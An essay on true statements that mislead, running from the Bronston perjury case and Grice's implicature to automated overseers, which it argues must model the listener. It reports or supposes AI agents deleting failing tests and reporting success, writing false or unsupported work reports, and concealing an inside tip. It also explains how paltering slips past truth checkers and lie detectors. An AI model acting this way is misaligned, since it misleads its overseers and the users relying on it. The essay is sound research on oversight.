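# Why Detecting Misleading True Statements Requires Modeling the Listener

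## What it means to mislead with a true statement

A misleading statement leads its audience to a false belief that matters to them. Some misleading statements are true, and these are harder to catch than false ones because every sentence in them passes a fact-check. Lawyers and philosophers of language have long argued about such cases. AI developers now face a version of the problem because they want automated systems to check what AI models tell people, which requires deciding what those systems should look for.

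A well-known legal example comes from a bankruptcy hearing in June 1966. Samuel Bronston owned a film production company that had petitioned for an arrangement with its creditors, and a creditor's lawyer was questioning him under oath about foreign bank accounts. The lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and Bronston said he did not. When the lawyer asked whether he had ever had any, Bronston answered that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. The lawyer then asked about nominees, people who might hold accounts on his behalf.

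Both sides later agreed that these answers were literally true. Bronston had no Swiss account on the day of the hearing, and his company had once kept one in Zurich. But he had also had a personal account at a Geneva bank from October 1959 to June 1964, with deposits and checks totaling more than $180,000. Anyone who took his answer in the ordinary way would conclude that he had never had a personal Swiss account. A jury convicted him of perjury and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *Bronston v. United States* (1973).

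Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the answer implied there had never been a personal account, and that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably hear it that way. But the statute punishes a witness who willfully states something he does not believe, and Bronston had only implied the part he did not believe. Burger also saw no reason why Congress would want the crime to cover such answers, since an alert lawyer could have resolved the matter with one more question. He worried, too, about juries guessing at intent. Honest witnesses often misunderstand questions, and they might fear prosecution for whatever a careless examiner read into their replies.

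### Lying, misleading, deceiving and paltering

*Lying*, in the ordinary sense, is deliberately saying something false that one does not believe. *Misleading* is leaving the audience with a false belief that matters to them, even if the statement was true and no one meant to mislead. *Deceiving* is causing a false belief on purpose, whether by a lie, a true statement or a forged document. *Paltering* is deliberately using true statements to create a false impression.

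Small changes to the hearing show how the four differ. In each row, the lawyer has just asked whether Bronston ever had a Swiss account of his own.

| What happens | Lying | Misleading | Paltering | Deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He mentions the company's account to hide his own, and the lawyer concludes that he never had one | no | yes | yes | yes |
| He thinks the question is about the company, and the lawyer draws the same conclusion | no | yes | no | no |
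| He mentions the company's account to hide his own, but the lawyer already holds the Geneva bank statements | no | no | yes | no |
| He says "No, never," and the lawyer believes him | yes | yes | no | yes |

The real case probably belongs in the top row. The jury found that Bronston intended to mislead, and Burger acknowledged that the answers may have been "shrewdly calculated to evade." He was more tentative about the lawyer, who "may have assumed" a denial, but the lawyer's switch to asking about nominees suggests that he did.

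Bronston speaks the same words in the top three rows. Whether he is paltering depends on his purpose, and whether he misleads depends on what the lawyer comes to believe. Deceiving takes both. (Usage varies here. Anthropic, in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, counts an attempt to create false beliefs as deception, so the lawyer with the bank statements would be a target of deception on that definition.)

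Questions about a speaker's purpose are harder to answer when the speaker is an AI system, because it is often unclear what the system believes or intends. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposes standards for AI truthfulness, therefore redefines an AI lie as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth, whatever the system may believe. Misleading does not need to be redefined for AI systems, because its definition does not depend on the speaker's beliefs or intentions.

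### From what a speaker says to what a hearer understands

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how a true answer can convey something false. He distinguished a sentence's *literal content*, which is what its words mean, from *implicature*, which is what a speaker conveys without saying it. Hearers work out an implicature by assuming that the speaker is cooperative.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice spelled out that assumption as a *cooperative principle*, by which people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. He then listed more specific maxims, some of which concern truthfulness and clarity. The two that matter most for misleading truths are the maxim of quantity (be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more so) and the maxim of relation (be relevant).

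The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* includes one of Grice's examples. A driver says that he is low on gas, and somebody replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply literally means only that a station is there, but the driver also gathers that it is open and has gas to sell, because otherwise there would be little point in mentioning it. If the person who replied knew that the station had closed for the night, they would have misled the driver with a true sentence.

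At the bankruptcy hearing the same kind of reasoning would go as follows.

1. The lawyer asked about Bronston's own accounts, and Bronston talked about the company's.
2. Taken literally, that does not answer the question. But Bronston seems to be cooperating, so he presumably thinks the company's account is relevant to it.
3. If he had once had an account of his own, that would be the very information the lawyer wanted. Bronston would know this, and by the maxim of quantity he would have supplied it.
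4. The company's account is therefore worth mentioning only if it is the nearest thing to a Swiss account that he ever had.
5. Bronston can see that the lawyer will reason this way, and he does nothing to prevent it.
6. So Bronston means that he never had a personal account.

Two years before Grice's paper was published, Burger described much of this inference in a footnote. He wrote that a questioner will assume an odd reply has some logical justification, because competent witnesses don't usually wander off the subject. An answer about the company's account would address a question about Bronston's own account only if it implied a denial.

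The denial does not follow deductively from Bronston's answer, since he could have added "and I had one in Geneva" without contradicting himself, which is one way to tell an implicature from literal content. Inferring the denial also requires assuming that he was cooperating. A lawyer who dropped that assumption would have had no reason to hear a denial and would probably have asked again. Burger's ruling more or less requires lawyers to drop it, at least in cross-examination. So the same true sentence may mislead a friend over dinner but not a wary examiner.

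People can disagree about where literal content ends and implicature begins. The trial judge in Bronston's case gave the jury the example of a man who entered a store fifty times in a day but, when asked how many times he went in, answered five. On a Gricean reading, the answer is literally true, since anyone who went in fifty times also went in five times, but the listener relies on the maxim of quantity and wrongly infers that he went in only five times. Burger doubted that the answer was even "technically true," saying that truth has to be determined with reference to the question. If he is right, even checking whether a statement is true requires knowing what the speaker was replying to.

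According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on implicature, linguists and philosophers have since modified Grice's maxims, and relevance theorists have replaced them with a principle of communicative efficiency. These theorists all agree that hearers infer more than the literal meaning of the words, but they disagree about which principles hearers use to do so.

### Routes from a truth to a false belief

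Implicature is one way for a true statement to mislead, and there are others:

- Implicature: a student who has failed every exam tells her parents, "I didn't pass all of them."
- Omission: a seller describes a house's new roof and leaves out that the cellar floods every spring.
- Selection of evidence: a company reports the two trials in which its drug worked and not the five in which it did nothing.
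- Framing: a headline announces that a pill doubles the risk of a blood clot, when the risk has gone from one in ten thousand to two.
- Irrelevant answer: Bronston, when the lawyer asks about his own accounts, describes the company's.

These ways of misleading overlap. Bronston's answer, for example, was irrelevant on its face, worked by implicature, and left out Geneva. But they make different demands on a checker. If the article gives the underlying numbers, everything needed to notice a problem with the headline may be on the page. With the drug trials, a checker has to know about five studies that the company never mentioned.

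Omission is the hardest of these to define, because every statement leaves out almost everything. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, uses "lying by omission" to mean deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth." Under the definitions above, this is not lying, but it can be deceiving. Whether an omission meets this test depends on what the user already knows. For example, a buyer who has already seen the water marks in the cellar learns nothing new from hearing about the floods.

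### What an automated overseer has to judge

An *automated overseer* is an AI system that checks another AI system's outputs before people rely on them. It might block a response, attach a warning or score the response during training. One reason to automate this work is that a single model can hold millions of conversations at once, too many for people to check. Evans and colleagues also expect that people will find it harder to evaluate whether AI systems' statements are true as the systems grow more capable.

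They distinguish two targets for such a check. A *broadly truthful* system avoids lying and avoids using true statements to mislead or misdirect. It is also clear and informative in conversation, and open about the limits of its knowledge. A *narrowly truthful* system only has to avoid stating falsehoods. The narrow standard does not depend on why the system made a statement or how any particular listener reacts to it. It almost never requires the system to disclose anything, since silence is nearly always allowed.

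Evans and colleagues want AI systems to be broadly truthful, but they base their proposed standard on narrow truthfulness. They argue that broad truthfulness is too vague for developers to know what it requires or for an institution to enforce it fairly. Even the narrow version has to be relaxed somewhat to be usable, so their working target is the *negligent falsehood*, a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that the AI system could feasibly have recognized as such.

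This is close to Burger's position. Bronston's testimony would pass the narrow standard, and both positions penalize only falsehood because judgments about anything further are too uncertain to justify penalties. Both also rely on further questions to expose statements that are true but misleading. Burger relied on the questioner to ask the next question, while Evans and colleagues describe *truthfulness amplification*, in which a user asks a truthful AI system whether, for instance, a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading.

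Follow-up questions are a safeguard, but a listener has to suspect something before asking one. At the hearing, a lawyer whose job was to find hidden assets heard an answer that did not fit the question and moved on. A person reading a fluent summary of medical research gets no comparable warning when the summary leaves out the unfavorable trials. Burger noted that fraud law goes further and can punish someone for creating a false impression with literally true statements. His reason was that a fraudster generally selects and arranges those statements, whereas in court the lawyers and the judge largely control what comes out. An AI system writing a report for a user also selects and arranges its statements, so in this respect fraud law looks like the better model for it.

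Blocking only falsehoods would also push some systems toward paltering. Evans and colleagues worry about systems that say whatever best serves a goal, such as closing a sale. If an overseer blocks only false statements, such a system can still choose among true ones, and some of the most effective of those may be misleading. The narrow standard would still remove a lot of harm, as its proposers claim. But lie detectors for AI models would not catch the shift to paltering, because they try to check whether a system believes what it says, and a paltering system does.

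At least one developer has already adopted the broader rule. Anthropic's constitution prohibits Claude from ever trying to create false impressions, including through "technically true statements," selective emphasis or misleading implicature. Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses. Applying the rule in that ranking requires some way to judge whether one response is more misleading than another.

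The constitution gives the example of someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness that wasn't caught in time, and who asks Claude whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic does not want Claude to simply say that nothing could have helped, but Claude can point out that hindsight brings a clarity the owner did not have at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. An overseer could check every sentence of that reply and find nothing false. Whether the reply misleads depends on whether this owner comes away believing that the illness was not preventable, or knowing that it was and feeling a little less guilty.

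## Why checking truth alone cannot detect misleadingness

The difficulty with the reply to the grieving pet owner is a general one. No check of truth alone can detect misleadingness, and the argument for this has four steps:

1. A truth checker's verdict depends only on a statement's literal content and on the facts.
2. Two cases can share the same literal content and the same facts, and yet the statement misleads the audience in one case and not in the other.
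3. So a truth checker gives both cases the same verdict, and as a test of misleadingness that verdict is wrong in one of them.
4. If the two cases differ only in their audiences, what the checker lacks is information about the audience.

A truth checker computes a function $T(c, w)$ of a statement's content $c$ and the state of the world $w$. Whether the statement misleads is a function $M(c, w, h)$ that also depends on the hearer $h$. If $M$ differs between any two hearers for the same $c$ and $w$, no function of $c$ and $w$ alone can equal $M$, so even a perfect truth checker with access to every relevant fact cannot compute it.

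Bronston's case contains such a pair. His answer would mislead a lawyer who didn't have the Geneva bank statements but not a lawyer who did, even though both would hear the same words about the same accounts.

"The facts" here are the facts that the statement is about. A checker that also counts the hearer's beliefs among the facts is already using information about the audience, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim that such information is needed. Burger's point that literal content can depend on the question doesn't remove this need, because the hearer can change while the question stays the same.

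### What truth checkers take as input

Existing fact-checking methods bear out the first premise. Schmidt and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, give the formula behind FActScore, a measure of how accurate an AI-written text is. FActScore splits the text into its smallest self-contained claims and computes the share of them that a reference source supports:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

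Here $y$ is the text, $A_y$ is the set of claims in it and $C$ is the reference source. The formula has no term for a reader. It gives the fraction of claims that $C$ supports, so a text with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9.

A fact-checking method can lose implicatures before scoring starts. *FactReasoner* (2025) presents another method for checking long texts. Its prompt tells a language model to split a paragraph into claims, each of which "must not include any information beyond what is explicitly stated." If a paragraph only suggests something false, the method never looks for evidence about the suggestion. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), a paper on evaluating summaries, defines factuality as a statement's truthfulness relative to a source of truth. An evaluator using this definition has to understand the statement and the source, but does not have to consider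 how anyone else will understand them.

Some researchers deliberately exclude misleading true statements when they study deception. The labeling rules in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which evaluates deception between AI agents, do not count "leaving things out, or quoting true facts selectively." *Telling FIBS* (2026) presents a detector for statements that a model believes to be false, and it also excludes misleading but true statements from its aims. That detector checks the speaker's beliefs, which a fact-checker ignores. But those beliefs can be the same whoever is reading, so the argument still applies to a detector that takes them into account.

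More facts do help detect false claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (about 37 percent) that AI coding agents wrote after working on real software projects. Their detector compares each claim with the record of what the agent did. Judged against the researchers' own labels, it caught about 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and about 91 percent of its alarms were correct.

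In one case described by Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy," but the health check was for an older version. Comparing the claim with the record exposes that error. Suppose the agent had written only that the service was healthy. The record would support that claim, but a developer waiting for the fix would probably still conclude that the fix was live. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for the absence of false claims encourages them to leave things out.

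### The deleted tests

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that has a suite of automated tests, which check whether the program behaves as it should. Some of the tests fail, and the agent cannot find the fault, so it deletes the failing tests, runs the rest, and reports, "All tests in the suite pass." The report is true because the suite now contains only passing tests, but the code is still broken.

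A manager and a reviewer read the report. The manager assumes that the test suite is the one the company supplied, while the reviewer knows that this agent deletes tests when it gets stuck. Before reading, both assign a probability of 0.5 to the code working.

How far the report should move them depends on how likely they think the agent was to send it in each case. Bayes' rule combines those likelihoods with the starting probability:

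$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{works})\,P(\text{works})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{works})\,P(\text{works}) + P(\text{report} \mid \text{broken})\,P(\text{broken})}$$

The manager thinks that if the code works, the agent will very probably report that all tests pass, so he sets that likelihood at 0.9. If the code is broken, he expects some test to fail and the agent to mention it, so he gives the report a likelihood of only 0.1. For him the calculation runs:

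$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.05} = 0.9$$

The reviewer agrees that the report is 0.9 likely if the code works. But she expects the agent to remove whatever fails, so she thinks it is 0.9 likely if the code is broken too:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.45} = 0.5$$

The ratio between the two likelihoods determines how much each listener's belief changes. The manager thinks the report is nine times as likely if the code works as if it is broken, so his odds that it works go from even to nine to one. The reviewer thinks the report is equally likely either way, so she learns nothing about the code from it.

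So the manager ends up 90 percent confident of something false, which matters if he is deciding whether to release the program. The reviewer learns nothing from the report, but it doesn't mislead her. Both read the same true sentence about the same broken code, as the second premise requires, so a truth checker would approve the report for both.

The argument only needs such cases to be possible, and they seem to be uncommon in agents' ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps of work by four coding agents and found none in which the agent's version of the code passed its tests while the original tests failed. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave fourteen agent configurations small tasks, each with a shortcut that looked like finished work. For most configurations, there was no run among the 12 in which the agent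 both took the shortcut and reported the job as done.

Pressure can make models deceive more often, though. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version added an inducement to deceive, such as a threat, a reward, weak supervision or a conflicting goal. On the coding tasks, the models deceived in between 2 and 22 percent of the neutral versions and between 11 and 68 percent of the versions with an inducement. Those figures cover many kinds of cheating on code, so they are not an estimate of how often agents delete tests, let alone how often they describe the result in a strictly true sentence.

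### Updating on the fact that someone said it

In the calculation, the readers condition on the fact that the agent sent the report, rather than on what the report literally states. Collman, a critic of the truthfulness standard that Evans and colleagues propose, argues that hearers generally update on the fact that someone made a particular statement in a particular context. The statement's content is only part of what they learn.

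Collman gives a deliberately silly example. A user believes that a system will output "Everything is fine" when there is no nuclear launch and "Kittens are cute" when there is one. The system has correctly determined that there is no launch, but it outputs "Kittens are cute." This true sentence leads the user to believe that there has been a launch. Collman remarks that it would be strange to judge the output by assessing how cute kittens are. In a case this simple, an overseer could translate each output into what it means to the user and then check the translation, but Collman doubts that this would work for language in general.

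Professing ignorance can have a similar effect. Suppose a user has found a system to be very knowledgeable about some subject, and the system answers a question by claiming to have no idea. The user may reasonably infer that the question is harder than it looks. If the system in fact knew the answer, it has misled the user about the subject while appearing to make no claim about it. (It has also lied about itself, but a checker looking only for false claims about the subject would find none.)

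Probability theorists have studied the same phenomenon in puzzles where a truthful informant chooses what to reveal. Grünwald and Halpern discuss one in *Updating Probabilities* about three prisoners, A, B and C. Two of them will die, and each is equally likely to be the one who lives. A asks the jailer to name a prisoner other than A who will die, and the jailer truthfully answers "C."

The content of the jailer's answer rules out only that C is the survivor. That leaves A and B, so A might raise his estimate of his own chance of survival from one third to one half. But suppose A knows that the jailer names C only when he has to. If A were the survivor, the jailer could have named either B or C, and he would have named B. He named C, so B must be the survivor, and A now knows that he himself will die. A can infer this from a sentence about C because he knows how the jailer chooses what to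 say.

Grünwald and Halpern also give an exact condition for when a hearer can go by content alone. Let $U$ be the set of situations in which a message is true. Updating on the message's content gives the right answer if the message is equally likely in all of them:

$$P(\text{told } U \mid w) = P(\text{told } U \mid w') \quad \text{for all } w, w' \in U$$

In the coding example, suppose the code either works or is broken, and the agent's sentence is true in both situations because the agent can always delete whatever fails. The reviewer's likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.9 meet the condition. The content of the sentence rules out neither situation for her, so she is right to stay at 0.5. The manager's likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 do not meet the condition, and his extra confidence comes from an assumption about how the agent came to write the sentence.

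The manager applies Bayes' rule correctly. His mistake is in that assumption. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) similarly traces the trouble in the classic puzzles to conditioning in a space of possibilities too simple to represent how the informant chooses what to reveal, rather than to conditioning itself. To predict the manager's conclusion, an overseer therefore has to know, at least roughly, what the manager assumes about the agent, and neither the sentence nor the code contains that information.

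### Two objections and four levels of modeling

One could accept all this and still doubt that an overseer needs to model anyone. One objection is that implicature follows public rules of language, so an overseer could apply those rules to a text and check what it suggests as well as what it states, perhaps using grammar and logic but no psychology. Another is that developers could train a classifier on examples that people have labeled as misleading or not, and the classifier would learn the difference without being given a listener model.

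Both objections are partly right. How far they succeed depends on how much an overseer has to know about its audience, and there are at least four levels of this:

- *No modeling.* The overseer compares the report with the facts.
- *Linguistic convention.* It also knows what certain words and phrases customarily suggest to speakers of the language.
- *A typical reader.* It also predicts what readers of such a report usually conclude, given ordinary background knowledge.
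- *A particular reader.* It also takes account of what the person receiving this report already believes.

The table shows how an overseer at each level would handle the agent's report, if most readers resemble the manager.

| Level of modeling | Report goes to the manager | Report goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | misses the problem | correctly approves |
| Linguistic convention | misses the problem | correctly approves |
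| Typical reader | catches the problem | raises a false alarm |
| Particular reader | catches the problem | correctly approves |

### How far the rules of language go

The case for public rules is strongest for what Grice called *generalized implicatures*. The encyclopedia article *Conversational Implicature* explains that these are usually carried by a certain word or phrase, while *particularized implicatures* depend far more on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Some athletes smoke," which customarily suggests that not all of them do. People learn the common forms of implicature early, along with their native language. An overseer could store a list of such patterns and would not need to know who was reading.

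This would catch some misleading truths. Suppose the coding agent had deleted every failing test and then written, "I removed some of the failing tests." That is literally true, since removing all of them means removing some. The overseer's list turns "some" into "not all," which the record of the agent's work contradicts, so the overseer flags the report.

The list is much less useful for the agent's actual sentence. "All tests in the suite pass" customarily suggests that the suite contains some tests, which is true. To conclude that the code works, a reader has to know that programmers write tests to expose faults, and assume that nobody has removed the tests that exposed them. A dictionary of English phrases, however long, would not contain this knowledge about software and how people normally repair it.

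Particularized implicatures generally need this kind of supplement. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb about Paul's party and she replies that she has to work. To infer that she isn't going, Alan uses her words, his own question, the assumption that she is answering it, and background knowledge such as the fact that going to Paul's party is not work. The principles behind the inference may be public, but applying them requires the premises that the hearer will use.

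An overseer could catch the agent's report by adding a rule that readers take a report of passing tests to mean that the code works, as a defender of the objection might propose. But this rule is a generalization about what readers conclude, so an overseer that applies it is now modeling a typical reader.

Some rules do this without mentioning readers at all. *FormalJudge* (2026) writes several kinds of deception as logical formulas, one of which covers concealed tool failures:

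$$\text{error} \wedge \text{substantive} \wedge \neg\,\text{disclosed}$$

The formula flags an agent that hit an error, gave a substantive answer anyway and did not disclose the error. A similar formula could flag any agent that deletes tests, reports success and does not disclose the deletion. That formula would catch the report to the manager, so an overseer can sometimes catch a misleading truth without predicting anything about readers while it runs.

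Somebody still has to predict what readers will assume. Agents do many things that they never disclose, and whoever writes the formula includes deleted tests because readers of a test report would assume that nobody had deleted any. The formula applies that judgment to every audience, so it also raises a false alarm when the report goes to the reviewer. It would miss an agent that weakened the tests instead of deleting them, unless the writer had thought of that too. If there are only a few, well-known ways to mislead, such formulas may be all an overseer needs.

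Collman's kitten example is harder for any public rule to handle. The link between kittens and a nuclear launch exists only in one user's mind, not in English or in what most people believe, so an overseer that knew everything about how English speakers talk would see a harmless remark.

### What a trained classifier learns

A listener model is anything that predicts what a given audience will believe after receiving a statement in a given context. A classifier can meet this definition without a separate component that represents the listener. Whether it does depends on what its inputs contain and what its labels record.

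Suppose the classifier receives the agent's report and the record of the agent's work, but no information about the reader. It must return the same verdict for the manager and the reviewer. If 80 percent of readers think like the manager, the classifier is most accurate when it always flags this report, which is correct for 80 percent of readers. More training examples cannot raise that figure, because nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two readers.

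The meaning of a classifier's verdict depends on its training labels. If researchers show reports to people and record whether each person comes away with a false belief, a classifier trained on those labels predicts whether readers will be misled, so it is a listener model even if its developers don't call it one. If labelers instead record whether a report seems misleading to them, they stand in for the audience, and the classifier learns to predict the judgments of people like them.

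*DecepEval*, for example, uses a language model to judge whether an agent has deceived anyone. To test the judge, Xu and colleagues had five volunteers evaluate each of 100 randomly sampled cases. The judge agreed with the volunteers' combined verdict 97 percent of the time.

Combining the five volunteers' verdicts into one hides any disagreement among them. The judge's agreement with the combined verdict is good evidence about how it performs for a typical reader, but not about readers who know something unusual. The judge and the volunteers disagreed mainly over information that agents had implicitly concealed, which the judge flagged more readily. Those cases are the closest to misleading truths, so the 97 percent probably overstates how well the judge and the volunteers would agree on misleading truths alone.

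A model asked to detect deception can also end up checking facts instead. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined the reasons that Mistral, a language model, gave for its errors in judging whether messages were deceptive. Mistral relied mainly on factual accuracy and tended to accept deceptive messages that were coherent and consistent with the facts. An overseer that judged messages this way would approve the coding agent's report, and developers who tested it mostly on outright lies might not notice the problem.

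### Telling one reader from another

An overseer needs information about the manager and the reviewer as individuals to distinguish them, but it may not need much. Here it only needs to know that the reviewer knows this agent deletes tests, which it might learn from an earlier message in which she complained about the deletions. The overseer could then change one number in the calculation, the likelihood of the report if the code is broken, from 0.1 to 0.9, without simulating in detail how she thinks.

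The extra precision from modeling a specific reader is often not worth having. If an overseer with a model of a typical reader adds a note that the agent deleted some tests, the manager learns something important and the reviewer loses only a few seconds. But the same model can lead the overseer to mistakenly approve a report that most readers would understand and the actual reader will not.

One session that Yang and colleagues studied comes close to this. An agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." The line did not establish that the code was clean, because Biome can print it even when it has found problems. A later check found a formatting error.

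If the agent had passed on the line and left the conclusion to the reader, its report would have been true. Yang and colleagues think showing the line would have revealed that it records only a completed run, and that seems right for a developer who knows Biome. But a newcomer might well read it the way the agent did. An overseer that considered only the experienced developer would approve the line for both readers.

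Some evidence suggests that AI models already adjust what they are inclined to report to what the recipient knows. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two open-weight models, Gemma and Qwen, on a story in which an automated trader acts on an inside tip and then reports to a manager named Amy. The trader must say whether it received non-public information before the announcement. In one version Amy knows only what the report will tell her, and in the other she already knows about the tip.

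The denial of the tip is false in both versions, so a truth checker would flag it in both, although it could hardly mislead an Amy who already knows about the tip. On average, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points stronger with an unaware Amy than with an informed one, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. A follow-up experiment on how the prompt described Amy's beliefs was inconclusive, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But its direction was the same for both models and both framings, and Shkolnikov changed only what Amy knew between the two versions. An overseer without that information would have less information about the audience than the model it was checking.

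## Which of a listener's false beliefs count

To tell whether a report misleads, an overseer has to know which beliefs matter to the reader. Predicting exactly how the report would change every belief the reader holds is not enough, because almost any statement makes some beliefs more accurate and others less accurate.

### Slippers at a baseball game

Collman gives the example of a system that tells a user about a real person, "Steve is the kind of guy who'd wear slippers to a baseball game." The user hears this as a description of Steve's character and revises many guesses about him, such as how relaxed he is and whether he pays his bills on time, so investigating whether he would actually wear slippers to a game would miss the point.

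Suppose Steve is in fact easygoing, friendly and careful with paperwork. The remark might change the user's probabilities like this:

| True fact about Steve | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| He is easygoing | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| He is friendly | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| He is careful with paperwork | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Two of these beliefs improve and one gets worse. Collman argues that such cases pose a dilemma. If a single worsened belief makes a statement misleading, then nearly every statement is misleading and an AI system could hardly say anything. But if improvements can make up for it, many deliberately misleading strategies become acceptable. Someone who wanted to keep Steve out of a bookkeeping job could surround the remark about slippers with a dozen accurate details about his hobbies, and most of the employer's beliefs about him would improve.

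In an online discussion of deceptive AI, one commenter said that the idea of an AI that never misleads its user about anything is incoherent. A simple example shows how hard that standard is to meet. Someone's lost keys are in the kitchen, but they think the kitchen, the hall and the car are equally likely. A friend truthfully says that the keys aren't in the car. If the searcher simply rules out the car, the probability of the hall rises from one third to one half. The friend has helped, but the searcher is now more confident that the keys are in the hall, which is false. This happens whenever a listener rules out some false possibilities and spreads their probability over the ones that remain, unless only the truth is left.

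"Incoherent" is a little too strong, since the friend could have said "They're in the kitchen," which would have made both false locations seem less likely to the searcher. But the searcher might then have wrongly inferred that the friend had just been in the kitchen, and no speaker can anticipate everything a listener might infer. The commenter's more workable demand was that an AI never mislead people in ways they consider important. That demand is coherent, but an overseer can enforce it only by knowing what those people consider important.

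A *material belief* is one that bears on the listener's question or the decision they face. The same beliefs often bear on both, but a belief may bear on one and not the other.

### The question under discussion

In *Information Structure in Discourse* (1996), the linguist Craige Roberts analyzed conversation as a joint attempt to answer questions, spoken or unspoken. The *question under discussion* is the one the participants are currently trying to answer. In *Lying and Misleading in Discourse* (2016), the philosopher Andreas Stokke argued that whether a speaker lies or merely misleads can depend on the question under discussion.

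To use the question as a test of materiality, an overseer can look at the probability the listener gives to the true answer, $a^*$. A statement $s$ misleads on the question if it lowers that probability:

$$P(a^* \mid s) < P(a^*)$$

In the case of the deleted tests, the manager presumably wants to know whether the code works. It doesn't, and the agent's report lowers the probability he assigns to that answer from 0.5 to 0.1, so the report counts as misleading for him. It doesn't count as misleading for the reviewer, because her probability stays at 0.5.

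But suppose the failing tests had been blocking an automatic nightly build, and the manager only wanted to know whether the build would run that night. It will, and the report makes him more confident of that. He still comes away falsely believing that the code works, but that belief doesn't count under the test because it isn't about what he asked.

That may be right for a manager who cares only about the build. But people don't always ask about what matters most to them. Collman points out that the appropriate answer to "What is 2 + 2?" can be "Duck!!" if a brick is flying toward the person asking.

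A house buyer might ask a seller about the roof. The seller describes the new roof but doesn't mention that the cellar floods. The buyer takes the seller's openness as a sign that the rest of the house is sound, and makes an offer. The seller would pass a test based only on the buyer's question, because she now has the right answer to it.

### The listener's decision

A test based on the buyer's decision would catch the omission, because her false belief about the cellar helped persuade her to make the offer. Sumers, Ho and colleagues connect the two ways of judging a statement in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (2023). They judge truthfulness by what the listener comes to believe and relevance by how well the listener then acts.

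The decision test compares what the listener would do before and after hearing the statement. Let $U(a, w)$ be the value to the listener of taking action $a$ when the state of the world is $w$. If the listener would have chosen $a_0$ before the statement and chooses $a_s$ after it, the statement does material damage when

$$U(a_s, w) < U(a_0, w)$$

where $w$ is how things really are.

For the manager, suppose going ahead with the code gains $G$ if it works and loses $L$ if it is broken, while holding it back gains and loses nothing. With probability $p$ that the code works, he should go ahead if $pG > (1-p)L$, which is the same as

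$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

The agent's report raises his $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9. The table shows how that affects three decisions he might face. The code is broken in every case.

| What he might do with the code | Gain if it works | Loss if broken | Confidence needed | Choice at 0.5 | Choice at 0.9 | Damage from the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send it to a tester | 10 | 5 | 0.33 | send | send | 0 |
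| Release it to customers | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | hold | release | 40 |
| Install it in a medical device | 10 | 190 | 0.95 | hold | hold | 0 |

The manager is equally wrong about the code in all three rows, but the report does damage only in the row where the confidence he needs is between 0.5 and 0.9. He would have sent the code to the tester even without the report, and even at 0.9 he isn't confident enough to put it in a medical device.

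Measuring the accuracy of the manager's beliefs would not separate these cases. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) proposes that communication should aim to maximize the rate at which a receiver with limited attention gains "verified, decision-relevant truths". It measures the receiver's progress with *log loss*, $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the receiver gives to the truth. The manager's $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so his loss rises from 1 bit to about 3.3 bits, whichever decision he faces. Log loss is a good measure of how far a belief has moved from the truth, but someone has to choose which beliefs to score.

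The decision test also has a weakness, which appears in the last row. Suppose the manager receives a second misleading report and takes it to be independent evidence of the same strength. His odds go from 9 to 1 up to 81 to 1, or about 98.8 percent, and he installs broken code in a medical device. An overseer that looked only at immediate decisions would have approved the first report, although the second could not have led him to install the code without it.

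Collman describes a version with several speakers. Three AI systems each supply one part of a false conclusion to a user who already believes the remaining part, and no system's statement is bad enough to penalize. An overseer who judged each statement by its effect on the user could hold only the last speaker responsible. The overseer therefore needs to consider which decisions the listener is likely to face later and which other statements are likely to reach the listener before then. Checking the question under discussion also helps, since the first report the manager received already left him with a worse answer to whether the code works.

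A report can also mislead when everything in it is relevant to the decision. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) examined groups of language models making a choice with limited memory for facts. Some facts supported the right option, some were decoys that favored a wrong one, and others were irrelevant. Giving priority to relevant facts kept more of the decoys in memory. Even with perfect relevance labels, accuracy was about 23 percentage points lower for Qwen and 31 points lower for Llama than under the baseline memory rule.

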